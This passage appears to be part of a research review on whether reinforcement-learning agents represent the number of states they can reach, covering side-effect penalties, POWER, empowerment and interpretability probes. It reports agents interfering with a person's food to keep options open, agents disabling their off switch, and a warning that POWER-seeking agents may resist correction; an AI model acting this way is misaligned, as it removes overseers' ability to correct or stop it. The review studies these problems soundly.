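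In the five-state example, their method relies on the fact that, up to a constant factor, an action's values for the five goals are the average of the reachability table's rows for the states it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. At A, the action that goes to H has the values 0, 0, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which is H's row, so the action must lead to H. The button at S has the values 0, 0.9, 0.09, 0.1 and 0.081, and the only mixture of rows that gives these values is 10% of A's row and 90% of D's.

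The method adds more when the agent has learned only a few goals, because with values for every goal we could read the count from the table. Suppose the agent has exact values for the goals A and B. The pairs of values are (0.81, 0.81) at S, (0, 0) at D, (0.9, 0.9) at H, (1, 0.81) at A and (0.81, 1) at B. All five pairs are different, so without the random button they determine every transition. We can then work out whether the agent can reach S, D or H, although none of them was a goal.

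One goal might not be enough. If the agent has learned only the goal H, its values at S, A and B are all 0.9, so we couldn't tell whether a move from H leads to A or back to S. If it led back to S, the count at H would be 5 instead of 3. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single, sufficiently varied reward function is enough in finite worlds without randomness, while random worlds generally need at least as many goals as states.

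They tested this on agents that learned values without an explicit model, so their results are better evidence than Richens and colleagues' experiment that ordinary training can instil a model. In three versions of a four-room gridworld, they recovered the model almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were certain, 4 when there was wind, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. They also trained an agent to move a simulated arm to four positions, then trained new policies only inside the model recovered from that agent. The new policies were nearly optimal at reaching particular speeds, which the original agent had never had as goals.

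The gridworlds vary in how random the moves are but not in whether the agent can go back, so they don't test how well the method handles a door that locks. But the method could help with false values, such as the 0.9 for goal A at D in the previous section, which made two states seem reachable from D. Even with that error, the values of staying at D across all five goals are much closer to those implied by ending up at D than to those of any other state. The recovered model would therefore show that D leads only to itself, giving the correct count of 1.

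## When does an agent have reason to use the total?

An agent that knows its goal doesn't need to know how many other states it can reach. At S with the goal A, it can choose its move from the values for A alone, as the first section showed. The total becomes useful when the agent has to act before it finds out what its goal is. Researchers have applied this idea by adding a measure of open options to the agent's reward, and the resulting agents do less damage to their surroundings. Some of them also take food away from people, because a person eating the food can reduce the number of states the agent can reach.

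### When the goal arrives late

Suppose the agent at S makes one move and then learns its goal, with all five states equally likely. From then on it can take the best route, so each state it might move to is worth its mean reachability. Staying scores 0.884, moving to H scores 0.56 and moving to D scores 0.2, so the agent should stay. (The values given earlier for a blind first move put the moves in the same order. They differ because they discount the first step and credit the agent for starting at S if S turns out to be the goal.)

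The average should cover only the goals that are still possible. If the agent knows that its goal is A or B, the averages are 0.81 at S, 0.9 at H and 0 at D, and it should go to H at once. But even unlikely goals can be worth keeping reachable. If S and D are equally likely to be the goal, and H, A and B share the remaining probability equally, the agent should stay at S unless the combined probability of S and D is below about 9%. Staying loses only a tenth of the value if the goal is H, A or B, whereas moving to H loses all of it if the goal is S or D.

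Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give the general condition. In their setup, an assistant starts without knowing its reward function, and a person reveals it at a random step t. If the assistant acts optimally after that, its expected return, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^t R̄(s_t)] + E[γ^(t+1) × POWER(s_t)],

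where R̄(s) is the reward of state s averaged over all the reward functions that might be the true one. The first part is what the assistant expects to collect up to the moment of revelation, and the second is what it can expect to achieve afterwards.

If R̄ is the same in every state, only POWER matters. This happens when the reward picks one goal state at random with equal chances, and POWER then ranks states in the same order as mean reachability. If the person reveals the reward function immediately, there is no earlier choice for POWER to affect, and if the person never reveals it, the assistant should maximize R̄. Most situations fall between these two cases. For example, an Uber driver with no customer yet has reason to wait close to many likely pickups.

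The theorem assumes that the assistant can't affect when the person reveals the reward. Turner and colleagues warn that outside this setup, an agent that maximizes its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it or move too far away for them to reach it easily.

If the chance of revelation is a fixed p at each step, the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The assistant can act as if each state gave a reward of (1 − p)R̄(s) + pE[V*(s)], with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. The term E[V*(s)] is the average of the optimal values over reward functions, so the total is part of what the assistant learns to predict.

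Ordinary goal-conditioned training gives the agent its goal at the start of each episode, which removes this reason to learn the total. Withholding the goal for the first few steps would restore it. Until the goal arrived, the value of a state would depend on the mean reachability of the states the agent might be in when it did, and a network would have to estimate that mean to predict the agent's return.

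### Penalising lost options

Designers can also have goals that they never tell the agent. Someone who asks a robot to carry a box across a room probably wants the vase on the way to survive, but may not think to mention it. Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability penalty, which the first section applied to the five-state example, protects such goals without listing them. The agent receives its task reward minus β times

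d(s;b) = (1/n) × the sum of max(R(b;y) − R(s;y), 0) over all states y,

where s is the current state, b is the baseline and β sets the strength of the penalty.

A simpler penalty would be 1 − R(s;b), which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible step. With S as the baseline, it is 1 at both H and D, while relative reachability gives 0.38 at H and 0.704 at D. Once an agent has broken one vase, the simpler penalty gives it no reason to avoid breaking more. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state doesn't help either, because the agent could never break eggs to make an omelette.

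The Box gridworld from the first section tests this difference. The agent has to move a box out of its way, either down into a corner or, by a slightly longer route, to the right. Both pushes are irreversible. Even if the agent pushes the box back from the right, it ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. With the simpler penalty, the agent pushed the box into the corner with every baseline tested. Relative reachability prevented this, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable than a box on the right.

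Relative reachability counts losses and ignores gains, so it isn't quite a penalty on the total. Suppose the agent would have ended up at H by default but went to D instead. Its mean reachability is 0.36 lower than it would have been, but the penalty is 0.56, because being able to reach D doesn't make up for losing H, A and B. To compute the penalty, the agent therefore needs the reachability of each state, not just the two totals. Krakovna and colleagues want this asymmetry. If an agent saved a dish of sushi from a conveyor belt but let a vase fall off and break, it might have as many options as before, but they would still want it penalized for breaking the vase.

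### Averaging a UVFA over future tasks

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) assume that after its current task the agent will get another task in the same world, which is to reach a hidden goal state drawn at random. The agent therefore receives an extra reward of β(1 − γ)M(s) at each step and βM(s) when the episode ends, where M(s) is mean reachability.

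In the five-state example, suppose the agent starts at S and the task gives a reward of 1, once, for arriving at H. The agent will go if β is below about 3.1. If the reward is for arriving at D instead, it will go only if β is below about 1.5. With β = 2, it would therefore accept the loss of options at H, the hub, but not at D, the dead end. In the experiments, the researchers used the highest β they tried that still let the agent do its task.

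They compared an exact calculation of the extra reward with an estimate from a universal value function approximator. This network had two streams, one for states and one for goals. Each stream had a hidden layer of 30 units and produced five numbers, and the network combined the two outputs with a dot product and a sigmoid. After each move, training updated the values for ten goals drawn from a store of 100 states that the agent had encountered. New states entered the store only occasionally, so it could include states from earlier episodes that the agent could no longer reach. They estimated mean reachability by averaging over a sample of ten possible goals.

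The agents played five gridworlds. Box is the world described above. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest route. The two Soko-coin worlds have two or three boxes, and the agent can push these against walls, where they get stuck, and still collect the same number of coins. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a person who will eat it. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi, or caused a side effect in the other worlds.

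| World | No extra reward | Reward for being able to return to the start | Future tasks, exact | Future tasks with a baseline, exact | Future tasks, UVFA | Future tasks with a baseline, UVFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Soko-coin-2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
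| Soko-coin-3 | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start worked only in Vase. In the Soko-coin worlds, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so collecting the first coin already makes the starting state unreachable, and the agent has no reason to be careful with the boxes.

The UVFA prevented 65 to 88% of side effects, depending on the world, and was the only version that could run in Soko-coin-3, where the exact method ran out of memory. This is the most direct evidence that a network trained on many goals can supply a useful total. The exact method did better where it could run, but errors in the network's values may not be the only reason. The UVFA agents used a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, so a goal 20 steps away counted for less than half as much. In Soko-coin-2 they also trained for a tenth as many episodes.

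Adding the total to the reward changed what the agents did, so in that sense they used it. But as with relative reachability, the designers wrote the averaging into the training, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would average without being rewarded for it.

### Why open options invite interference

The exact agent without a baseline took the sushi off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the agent can't reach any state in which the sushi still exists, so its total falls. Losing reachable states lowers the total no matter who causes the loss, so rewarding the total gives the agent a reason to stop other people from doing ordinary irreversible things.

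This doesn't depend on an unusual set of goals. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper analyses a world with two states, in which the default is to move from the first to the second with no way back. An agent that cares only about future tasks will stay in the first state if

F₁ > (1 − γ)F₂,

where F₁ and F₂ are the probabilities that the future goal is the first or the second state. With γ = 0.9, the agent resists the change unless the second state is at least ten times as likely to be the goal.

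The fix is to compare the agent with a reference agent that follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing, from the start of the episode for the same number of steps. The agent then earns reward for a future goal only when both agents have reached it. Without randomness, the goal's value is the smaller of the two discounted reachabilities, so a goal that would have become impossible anyway has no value.

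Suppose that in the five-state example, a conveyor carries the agent from S to H if it does nothing, but the agent can resist. Without the baseline, staying at S scores 0.884 and H scores 0.56, so the agent resists. With H as the baseline, the goals S and D no longer count. Staying at S now scores (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.81)/5 = 0.504, while H still scores 0.56, so the agent lets the conveyor take it.

In a world without randomness, no policy can beat the baseline on this reward, because no goal can be worth more to the agent than it is to the reference agent. The reward also gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the same baseline. For each goal, the relative reachability penalty is the baseline's reachability minus the smaller of the baseline's and the agent's reachability, and the agent can't change the baseline's reachability.

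In the experiments, the UVFA agent interfered with the sushi 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it. For the exact agent, the baseline reduced this from 1 to 0. But using the baseline requires someone to specify what would happen by default, which is often hard.

Researchers also have to decide when the default begins. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommended asking at each step what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. They had found that a baseline running from the start of the episode could lead an agent to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back to match the baseline again. The 2020 paper instead recommends the baseline that runs from the start of the episode. In its example, an agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open.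 Once the door is open, the step-by-step baseline treats a broken vase as the default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The longer baseline gives it one. To stop the agent from undoing its own work, the paper suggests rewarding it for every state in which the task is complete, instead of only for the act of completing it. This seems the better compromise, since designers are more likely to know what a finished task looks like than to foresee every side effect.

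A bad default can also let an agent do harm without penalty. If a car is on a winding road and its driver does nothing, it crashes. An agent that compares each action with doing nothing would therefore not be penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Randomness adds another problem. Suppose a person who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not stop the person on those occasions, but should avoid knocking over the vase itself on the others. This requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion if the agent had done nothing, which Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do outside a simulator.

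The baseline also doesn't determine how the agent will treat its off switch. In one gridworld, agents with a do-nothing baseline disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability. They left it alone when the penalty counted gains too, but penalizing gains also discourages agents from making improvements that people want.

### Can one auxiliary reward stand in for the total?

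Relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is impractical in a large world. *Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) replaces the states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be unrelated to the task. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses the example of a factory robot to explain why this might work. If the robot spills paint, it becomes worse at every goal that needs a clean floor, so preserving its ability at arbitrary goals may also preserve its ability at the goal its designers meant to specify.

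With k auxiliary rewards, the agent's reward for action a in state s is

R(s,a) − (λ/k) × the sum of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,do nothing)|,

where Qᵢ is the optimal value of an action under auxiliary reward i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Gains in ability cost as much as losses.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a game that has billions of states and is based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs green patterns that its reward ignores. They compared it with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

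| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

These agents had only one auxiliary reward. The researchers let an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the reward. They then spent a million steps learning its values before the main training began. The reward therefore reflected the structure of the game, although nobody chose it for its relevance to side effects. A cruder reward, a random weighted sum of the pixels, nearly halved the side effects on the task with randomly appearing cells but did little to reduce them on the other tasks.

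The benefit also varied with the levels. When the researchers repeated the easy task on other levels, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, compared with 27.8% on the original levels.

Turner and colleagues (2022) tested whether AUP also helps when an agent's goal changes partway through. They trained AUP agents in two gridworlds, this time with 20 auxiliary rewards, and switched them to a new reward function after ten steps. In the Box world, the AUP agent did better than an ordinary agent under 78% of 1,000 random reward functions. In a world where the side effect was bumping into a pacing person, it did better under only 49%. The researchers don't know why the results differed. In both worlds, the AUP agent did far better when the new reward function penalised the side effect and only slightly worse when the function rewarded it, so the agent had at least remained able to either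 cause or avoid the side effect.

### Do optimal values share a common factor?

Turner and colleagues suspect that one auxiliary reward was enough because a state's optimal value is strongly correlated across reward functions. A state that is good for one goal would then tend to be good for others, so preserving optimal value for one goal would preserve it for most others. They suggest this might also explain how Schaul and colleagues' network could learn regularities across goals. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* makes the same connection and calls the correlation speculation.

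If there is such a common factor, it is essentially POWER, because averaging values over reward functions leaves only what they have in common. A network that learned this factor to predict many values would therefore have learned something close to the total. The correlation matters here for that reason, but the SafeLife study didn't measure it.

In the five-state example, the correlation between the values for different goals varies widely. Across the five states, it is 0.98 for goals H and A but −0.73 for D and A, and the average over all ten pairs of goals is only 0.18. With random uniform rewards and γ near 1, differences in POWER account for about 39% of the variation in value between states. So a common factor exists, but most of the variation depends on the particular reward.

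One auxiliary reward can work quite well even with a correlation this weak. Under a random uniform reward, AUP penalises ending up at D more than ending up at H whenever D's reward is below the best of the rewards at H, A and B, which happens three times out of four. Averaging over five random rewards raises the probability of a larger penalty at D to about 94%. Turner and colleagues likewise needed about five auxiliary rewards for good performance in the small Box world.

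This pattern did not hold in SafeLife, where agents with four or eight auxiliary rewards did worse than those with one, which surprised the researchers. A strong common factor could explain why extra rewards didn't help, but not why they made the agents do worse. Poorly learned values may partly explain this, since the study found that auxiliary rewards built from longer summaries of the screen were harder to learn. The weak results with random pixel sums also count against a strong common factor, unless the values of those rewards were too hard to learn as well.

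Schaul and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either. Their network needed the table of values to be compressible, and a table can be compressible even when different goals favour opposite states. For example, two numbers per state capture most of the five-state table, although D and A are strongly opposed.

The single reward may have worked for other reasons. For example, the penalty may have helped agents learn the task itself. AUP agents started the main training 1.1 million steps late but caught up with PPO on the easy task by step 2.5 million, and Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty gave them a helpful extra signal.

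Alternatively, the penalty may have mostly measured visible change. The auxiliary reward was a summary of the screen, so destroying a green pattern could change the reward's expected future value even if the agent lost no options. Visible change can't fully explain the results, though, because a separate agent with a direct penalty on every changed cell behaved differently. It usually disturbed fewer green cells but got less reward on the tasks, partly because it avoided changes that AUP barely penalizes, such as moving a crate that the agent can move back. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by computing the values of many unrelated rewards at the same SafeLife states and measuring how much of their variation a single factor explains.

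### Later work

Later researchers applied the idea to other agents' options. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) rewarded a helper for the number of states that another agent, the leader, might be in after n steps of following its own policy. In one gridworld, only the helper could hold a door open, and it learned to do so when it planned far enough ahead. In another, the leader's goal was at the closed end of a corridor. A helper with a short horizon blocked the entrance, because going in would have reduced the leader's choices, but a helper with a longer horizon stayed out of the way.

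The count required too much computation in larger games, so Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded the helper for how unpredictable the leader's next action was. In a game of tag, helpers with this reward protected the leader better than helpers that shared the leader's own reward. The researchers think this is because the leader's choices gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when it was caught.

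*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has an assistant increase a person's empowerment. Its main stated risk is that some goals require giving up other options, as in the blocked corridor. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains coding assistants to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the important decisions to the programmer. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how helping one person can hurt another. *Be Considerate* (2021) had earlier proposed that agents take into account the future welfare and agency of everyone their actions affect.

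For language-model agents, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's penalty for departing from a cautious default but replaces the auxiliary values with scores from overseers, such as smaller models. Other recent work looks at single actions instead of reachable states. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts agents' actions by how reversible they are, and *Revisable by Design* (2026) studies agents whose instructions change partway through a task, a practical version of the goal that arrives late. If an action conflicts with the new instructions and has no exact inverse, the agent has to compensate for it or accept the result, and using a better model doesn't remove this problem. One of the paper's remedies is to postpone irreversible steps, as the agent at S does by waiting.

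## Does anything inside a trained network stand for the total, and would it be a concept of optionality?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a network trained on many goals encodes the number of states the agent can reach. Researchers have looked inside agents for related information, such as the route an agent plans to take, how freely chess pieces can move, and how closely a place resembles the goal. An agent could represent any of these without representing how many states it can reach.

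### What probes and edits measure

In the Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied, each layer holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. Their linear probe computes a weighted sum of a square's 32 numbers for each of five possible answers ("never", or one of four directions). With only 160 weights, the probe can hardly work out a plan by itself, and probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse.

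A *control task*, like the random numbers in the AlphaZero study, tests whether a probe is only memorising. If the probe predicts random labels as well as real ones, its accuracy is no evidence that the network encodes the real quantity.

A probe can also find the wrong quantity. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes a search for a value estimate inside an agent that played a ball game. The probe, trained without labels, instead picked out which side the ball was on and which side it was approaching.

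An edit adds the probe's weights for one answer, such as "never", to the network's activity, which raises that answer's score. McGrath and colleagues warn that such an edit may push a network into activity it would never produce otherwise. Concepts are also entangled. In chess, if a queen can't move without exposing its king to check, nobody can change whether the opponent can capture the queen without changing other facts about the position. The number of reachable states is an extreme case, because any change to the world that alters the number also alters which states are reachable.

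### Mobility in chess and streets in London

McGrath and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They looked in AlphaZero for concepts including *mobility*, Stockfish's score for how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. They also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from six of Stockfish's scores. Material, the value of the pieces on the board, became a useful predictor after about 16,000 training steps, and mobility after about 32,000.

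AlphaZero's evaluations came to track mobility. But the mobility scores in that analysis came from Stockfish, not from AlphaZero's activity, so the analysis doesn't show that AlphaZero computes or uses mobility. Mobility is also closer to the number of moves available now than to the number of positions that could arise later, and AlphaZero's only goal is to win.

There is a parallel in people. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, taught 24 volunteers the streets of Soho in London and scanned their brains while they navigated a film of the area. When a volunteer entered a new street, activity in the right posterior hippocampus followed the change in the number of connecting streets. This happened only when volunteers had to find their own way, not when the researchers told them which button to press. Street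 width, line of sight and changes in the distance to the destination didn't explain the result.

The brain activity followed the *change* in the number of connecting streets, not the number itself, so someone probing an artificial network should look for both. But connecting streets are local options, like the moves available at H. A correlation in a brain scan also doesn't show that the activity guides choices.

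### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The edits that made Bush and colleagues' agent take a longer route are the best causal evidence, though their success rate varied between layers. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 81% of cases at the third layer, compared with 4% for random vectors, and in 56% at the first layer, compared with 32% for random vectors.

The plans also improved with thinking time. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. Among copies of the network saved throughout early training, those whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from the extra time.

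Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, reverse-engineered a similar network and found plans without using probes. Of its 96 channels (grids of activity with one number per square), 59 hold paths. High activity at a square in a "right" channel, for example, means a box there will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The researchers found similar structure in four more networks.

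These plans represent only what the agent will do, so a square labeled "never" may still be one step away and easy to reach. Counting the squares on the planned path gives something like the total of first visits under one policy.

The way the network builds its plans is more suggestive of computing a reachable set, which one could do by spreading outwards from the current position until nothing new appears. The Sokoban network extends paths one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and negative activity at obstacles stops them. But it then suppresses paths that conflict with stronger ones, whereas computing a reachable set would require keeping them all.

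Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't interpret 21 of the channels, so they haven't ruled out that the network represents a total. Erasing the other channels' memory had only a small effect, but this doesn't rule it out either, because the network could recompute a total from the board at every step.

### Exploration without counting options

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that pursues a single goal without rewards or demonstrations. The agent's contrastive critic gives each state s a list of numbers ψ(s). The paper proves that, under an assumption about what the critic learns, the agent acts as if it received a reward of ψ(s)·ψ(g) at each state, which measures how closely the state resembles the goal g in the agent's own encoding. The paper uses this implicit reward to explain why the agent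 explores, rather than a preference for having options, which heading for unfamiliar rooms can suggest.

At the start of training, nearly every state resembles the goal. As the agent explores without finding the goal, the critic learns to tell the visited states apart and they resemble the goal less, so unvisited states become more attractive. Once the agent finds the goal, the states along the successful route come to resemble it more.

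Edits to the encoding support this account. When Bastankhah and colleagues gave a patch of one room the goal's encoding, the agent visited that room much more often, and it often detoured to the patch even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite encoding, the agent avoided it and found other routes. Neither edit changed how many places the agent could reach from those rooms.

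This resemblance could mislead a probe. Before the agent finds the goal, frequently visited states have low resemblance, so the quantity partly measures familiarity. A probe for openness might pick up this quantity instead in a maze where the open areas are also the familiar ones.

The study gives some reason to think a network could learn a total it wasn't trained to compute. The exploration appeared even in a table that stored a short list of numbers for each state. When the researchers replaced the lists with a separate number for every pair of state and goal, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. Compression therefore produced a useful quantity as a by-product, and an earlier section showed that compressing a table of values can preserve something close to its row averages.

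### What a policy can leave out

An encoding of the goal can be enough for learning the right values but not for learning the right actions. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent on a line that can step left or right. Goals one step to the left and one step to the right have the same value, so an encoding that keeps only the distance to the goal predicts every value perfectly, but the agent can't use it to choose a direction.

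They call an encoding *value-sufficient* if, together with the current state, it determines the optimal value, and *action-sufficient* if it keeps everything about the goal that helps predict the optimal action. They prove that value-sufficiency doesn't guarantee action-sufficiency. In experiments on a task with three cubes, a robot-arm agent succeeded 16% of the time with a goal encoding learned from values and 41% with one learned from actions. When the agent saw only images, the success rates on a cube task were 5% and 53%.

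The reverse case matters more for the total. In a small gridworld where exact calculation was possible, an encoding that kept only the goal's direction and discarded its distance was still enough for successful control. These results concern encodings of goals. A total would be part of the encoding of the current state, but a similar argument applies there.

In the original five-state example, the door from S to H locks behind the agent. If the door instead stayed open in both directions, an agent at H could reach all five states rather than three, and its mean reachability would be 0.902 rather than 0.56. Yet the same policy is optimal in both versions, so an agent can act optimally without distinguishing a locked door from an open one. When the goal is S or D, an agent at H should try the door, because that is the best move if the door is open, and no move can reach the goal if it is locked.

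A value network does need to distinguish an open door from a locked one, because the value of goal S from H is 0.9 with the door open and 0 with it locked. But a policy trained from that network may not learn the distinction. Hyeon and colleagues' policies, for example, learn from how much a move raises the value, V(s′,g) − V(s,g). For an unreachable goal this difference is 0 whatever the agent does, so the policy learns nothing from it.

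If the policy and the value network share layers, training the value network may keep information about the total in those layers. If the networks are separate, the policy may lose it. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that separate policy and value networks specialise in different information, so an experimenter should probe both.

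Even an agent that receives reachability information may not use it. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, gave agents an exact list of distances between the goal and 256 landmarks in a maze. In a large maze with a four-legged robot, the agents succeeded 30% of the time with the exact list and 32% with a list of random numbers that only identified the goal. Giving agents a list for their current position instead of the goal more than doubled success, but random numbers again worked at least as well as exact distances. The agents benefited from knowing precisely where they were, but apparently not from the distances themselves.

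### When would an internal total be a concept?

A quantity inside a network would be a concept of optionality if it did roughly what the everyday idea does for people. Someone who understands what it is to be shut in can apply the idea to a building they have never seen, so at a minimum, the same probe should work across maps. If a probe needs new weights for every map, the network may only be distinguishing states, while the probe has learned how many states can be reached from each one.

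The readout should also separate the total from quantities that usually correlate with it, such as how often the agent visits a state, how central the state is and how valuable it is for the current goal. Experimenters could do this with matched pairs of cases in which the agent stands in the same cell, with the same goal and the same route to it, but a door at the far end of the building is open in one case and locked in the other. If training included both cases equally often, the main difference is how much of the building the agent can reach.

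A readout that passes this test might still be detecting only the door. To check, the door should sometimes lead to a cupboard and sometimes to a whole wing. A readout that tracks the total should rise much more for the wing.

Finally, the quantity should affect the agent's choices. If changing it never changes what the agent does, it is at most information that someone else could read from the network.

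These criteria are a matter of degree. People have a concept of optionality even though they judge their options badly in unfamiliar towns. Similarly, there would be a good case that a network has the concept if its readout worked on most new maps, even with larger errors on strange ones.

There is a case for calling the total an implicit concept even if we can only compute it from the network's answers. Someone who has never wondered whether their kitchen contains fewer than a thousand chairs still seems to believe that it does, because this follows so easily from what they know. Similarly, if a network has the right value for every goal, the total is just the sum of those values. It may seem odd to deny that an agent grasps its options if it can tell, for every place, whether it could get there.

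But the person with the kitchen can draw the conclusion and act on it, for instance by accepting a bet, whereas with an ordinary UVFA the experimenter has to do the adding. The standard is also too generous. We could use the same values to compute the number of reachable states whose names begin with a vowel, so by that standard the network would have an implicit concept of that number too.

The objections seem stronger, unless the agent itself queries many goals and combines the answers before acting. The total would then be available to the agent as well as to the experimenter. SUN, the exploring agent from an earlier section, does part of this. It scores many candidate goals with its value network, but picks the best one instead of adding up the scores.

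### Would different agents learn the same total?

John Wentworth has developed the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which is that very different learners will tend to learn the same high-level concepts, because the structure of the world makes some summaries useful to almost any learner. If optionality is such a summary, agents with different designs should all learn it.

According to the Platonic representation hypothesis, a related idea with more experimental support, networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they get better, even when their designs and training differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

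In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained models on different tasks about the same underlying world. Different tasks produced differently shaped representations, but models trained on several tasks developed similar ones, even when they had no tasks in common. Since each goal is a kind of task, this suggests that training on many goals may also lead agents towards a common map of their world. Network design can limit this convergence. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), several image networks became more alike after training to predict what happens next, but one with a different architecture did not.

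A common map doesn't imply a common total, though. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, roughly, different learners must share a summary if it accounts for everything that separate parts of the data have in common and can be worked out from each part alone. Suppose a world has two sealed rooms of ten cells each, and the data record which cells the agent can reach. The room the agent is in accounts for everything these records have in common, and knowing whether the agent can reach any single cell is enough to identify the room. The number of reachable cells is ten in both rooms, so it accounts for none of what the records have in common.

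The theorem is therefore better support for the idea that learners represent the reachable region than for the idea that they represent its size. Learners that agreed on the region could all compute the same count, but the argument doesn't require any of them to.

These methods would also most naturally produce different summaries. A UVFA's average may depend on how often each goal came up in training, the spread of visits in a successor representation depends on the policy, and a quasimetric's average distance depends heavily on the number used in place of infinity. The methods are therefore more likely to agree on which states are reachable than on a single measure of openness.

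Experimenters could test whether two networks encode the total in corresponding ways. They would fit a linear map from the first network's activity to the second's without using the counts, then check whether a probe trained to read the total from the second network also works on the mapped activity. If it does, the encodings correspond. If each network needs its own probe, they may have little in common except that the total can be decoded from both.

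### Representing options and wanting them

An agent can represent how many options it has without seeking more. The forum post *Simple Way to Prevent Power-Seeking AI* proposes training an agent on many tasks, averaging each state's value across those tasks to find "powerful" states, and using this measure of options to discourage agents from seeking power.

The clearest examples of agents that do seek options are agents whose designers rewarded them for it. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to reach states from which they could carry out many skills, an objective called empowerment. In Crafter, a survival game, the agents learned behaviour such as building a house. The researchers didn't reward house-building, but they did choose empowerment as the objective, so these agents don't show that goal-conditioned training produces a desire for options.

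Behaviour can help distinguish using options from wanting them. An agent that values options only because it doesn't yet know its goal should stop protecting them once it does. If it is at S and learns that its goal is the dead end D, it should go there at once. An agent that wanted open options for their own sake would hesitate, or would go only for a larger reward. It would also be some evidence of wanting if an agent on its way to a known goal regularly went out of its way to pull a lever that opens an unrelated wing of the building, and unfamiliarity or resemblance to the goal didn't explain this.

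### An experiment to find the total

A good experiment would use many small buildings with ordinary doors, one-way doors, and locked doors with keys. The agent would see the whole map and which keys it holds, so its input would determine the correct total. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) offers a precedent by comparing an agent's empowerment across a gridworld with and without a key. It subtracts one empowerment map from the other to show where the key helps.

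The experimenters should count reachable cells, not full states. If the agent can't put down a key, picking it up makes some states unreachable, as with the sword in the earlier gridworld. The number of reachable states could then fall just as new rooms opened.

Three groups of agents would share the same network design and buildings. One would always have the same goal, one would have many goals and learn each at the start of an episode, and one would learn its goal only after several moves. Only the last group has a reason to use the total, because it has to move before it knows its goal. The table shows what two hypotheses predict for a probe on new buildings.

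| Training | If practice with many goals is enough | If the agent must have a use for the total |
|---|---|---|
| One goal | No total | No total |
| Many goals, known from the start | Total | No total |
| Many goals, revealed late | Total | Total |

The network should not combine state and goal by a plain dot product, because that would guarantee a linear readout of the average value. Each probe should be compared with probes on the raw map, on an untrained network of the same design, and on the look-alike quantities alone. Its result would be evidence of learning only if it outperformed all three. The untrained network is included because even random layers can make a quantity easier to read than it was in the input.

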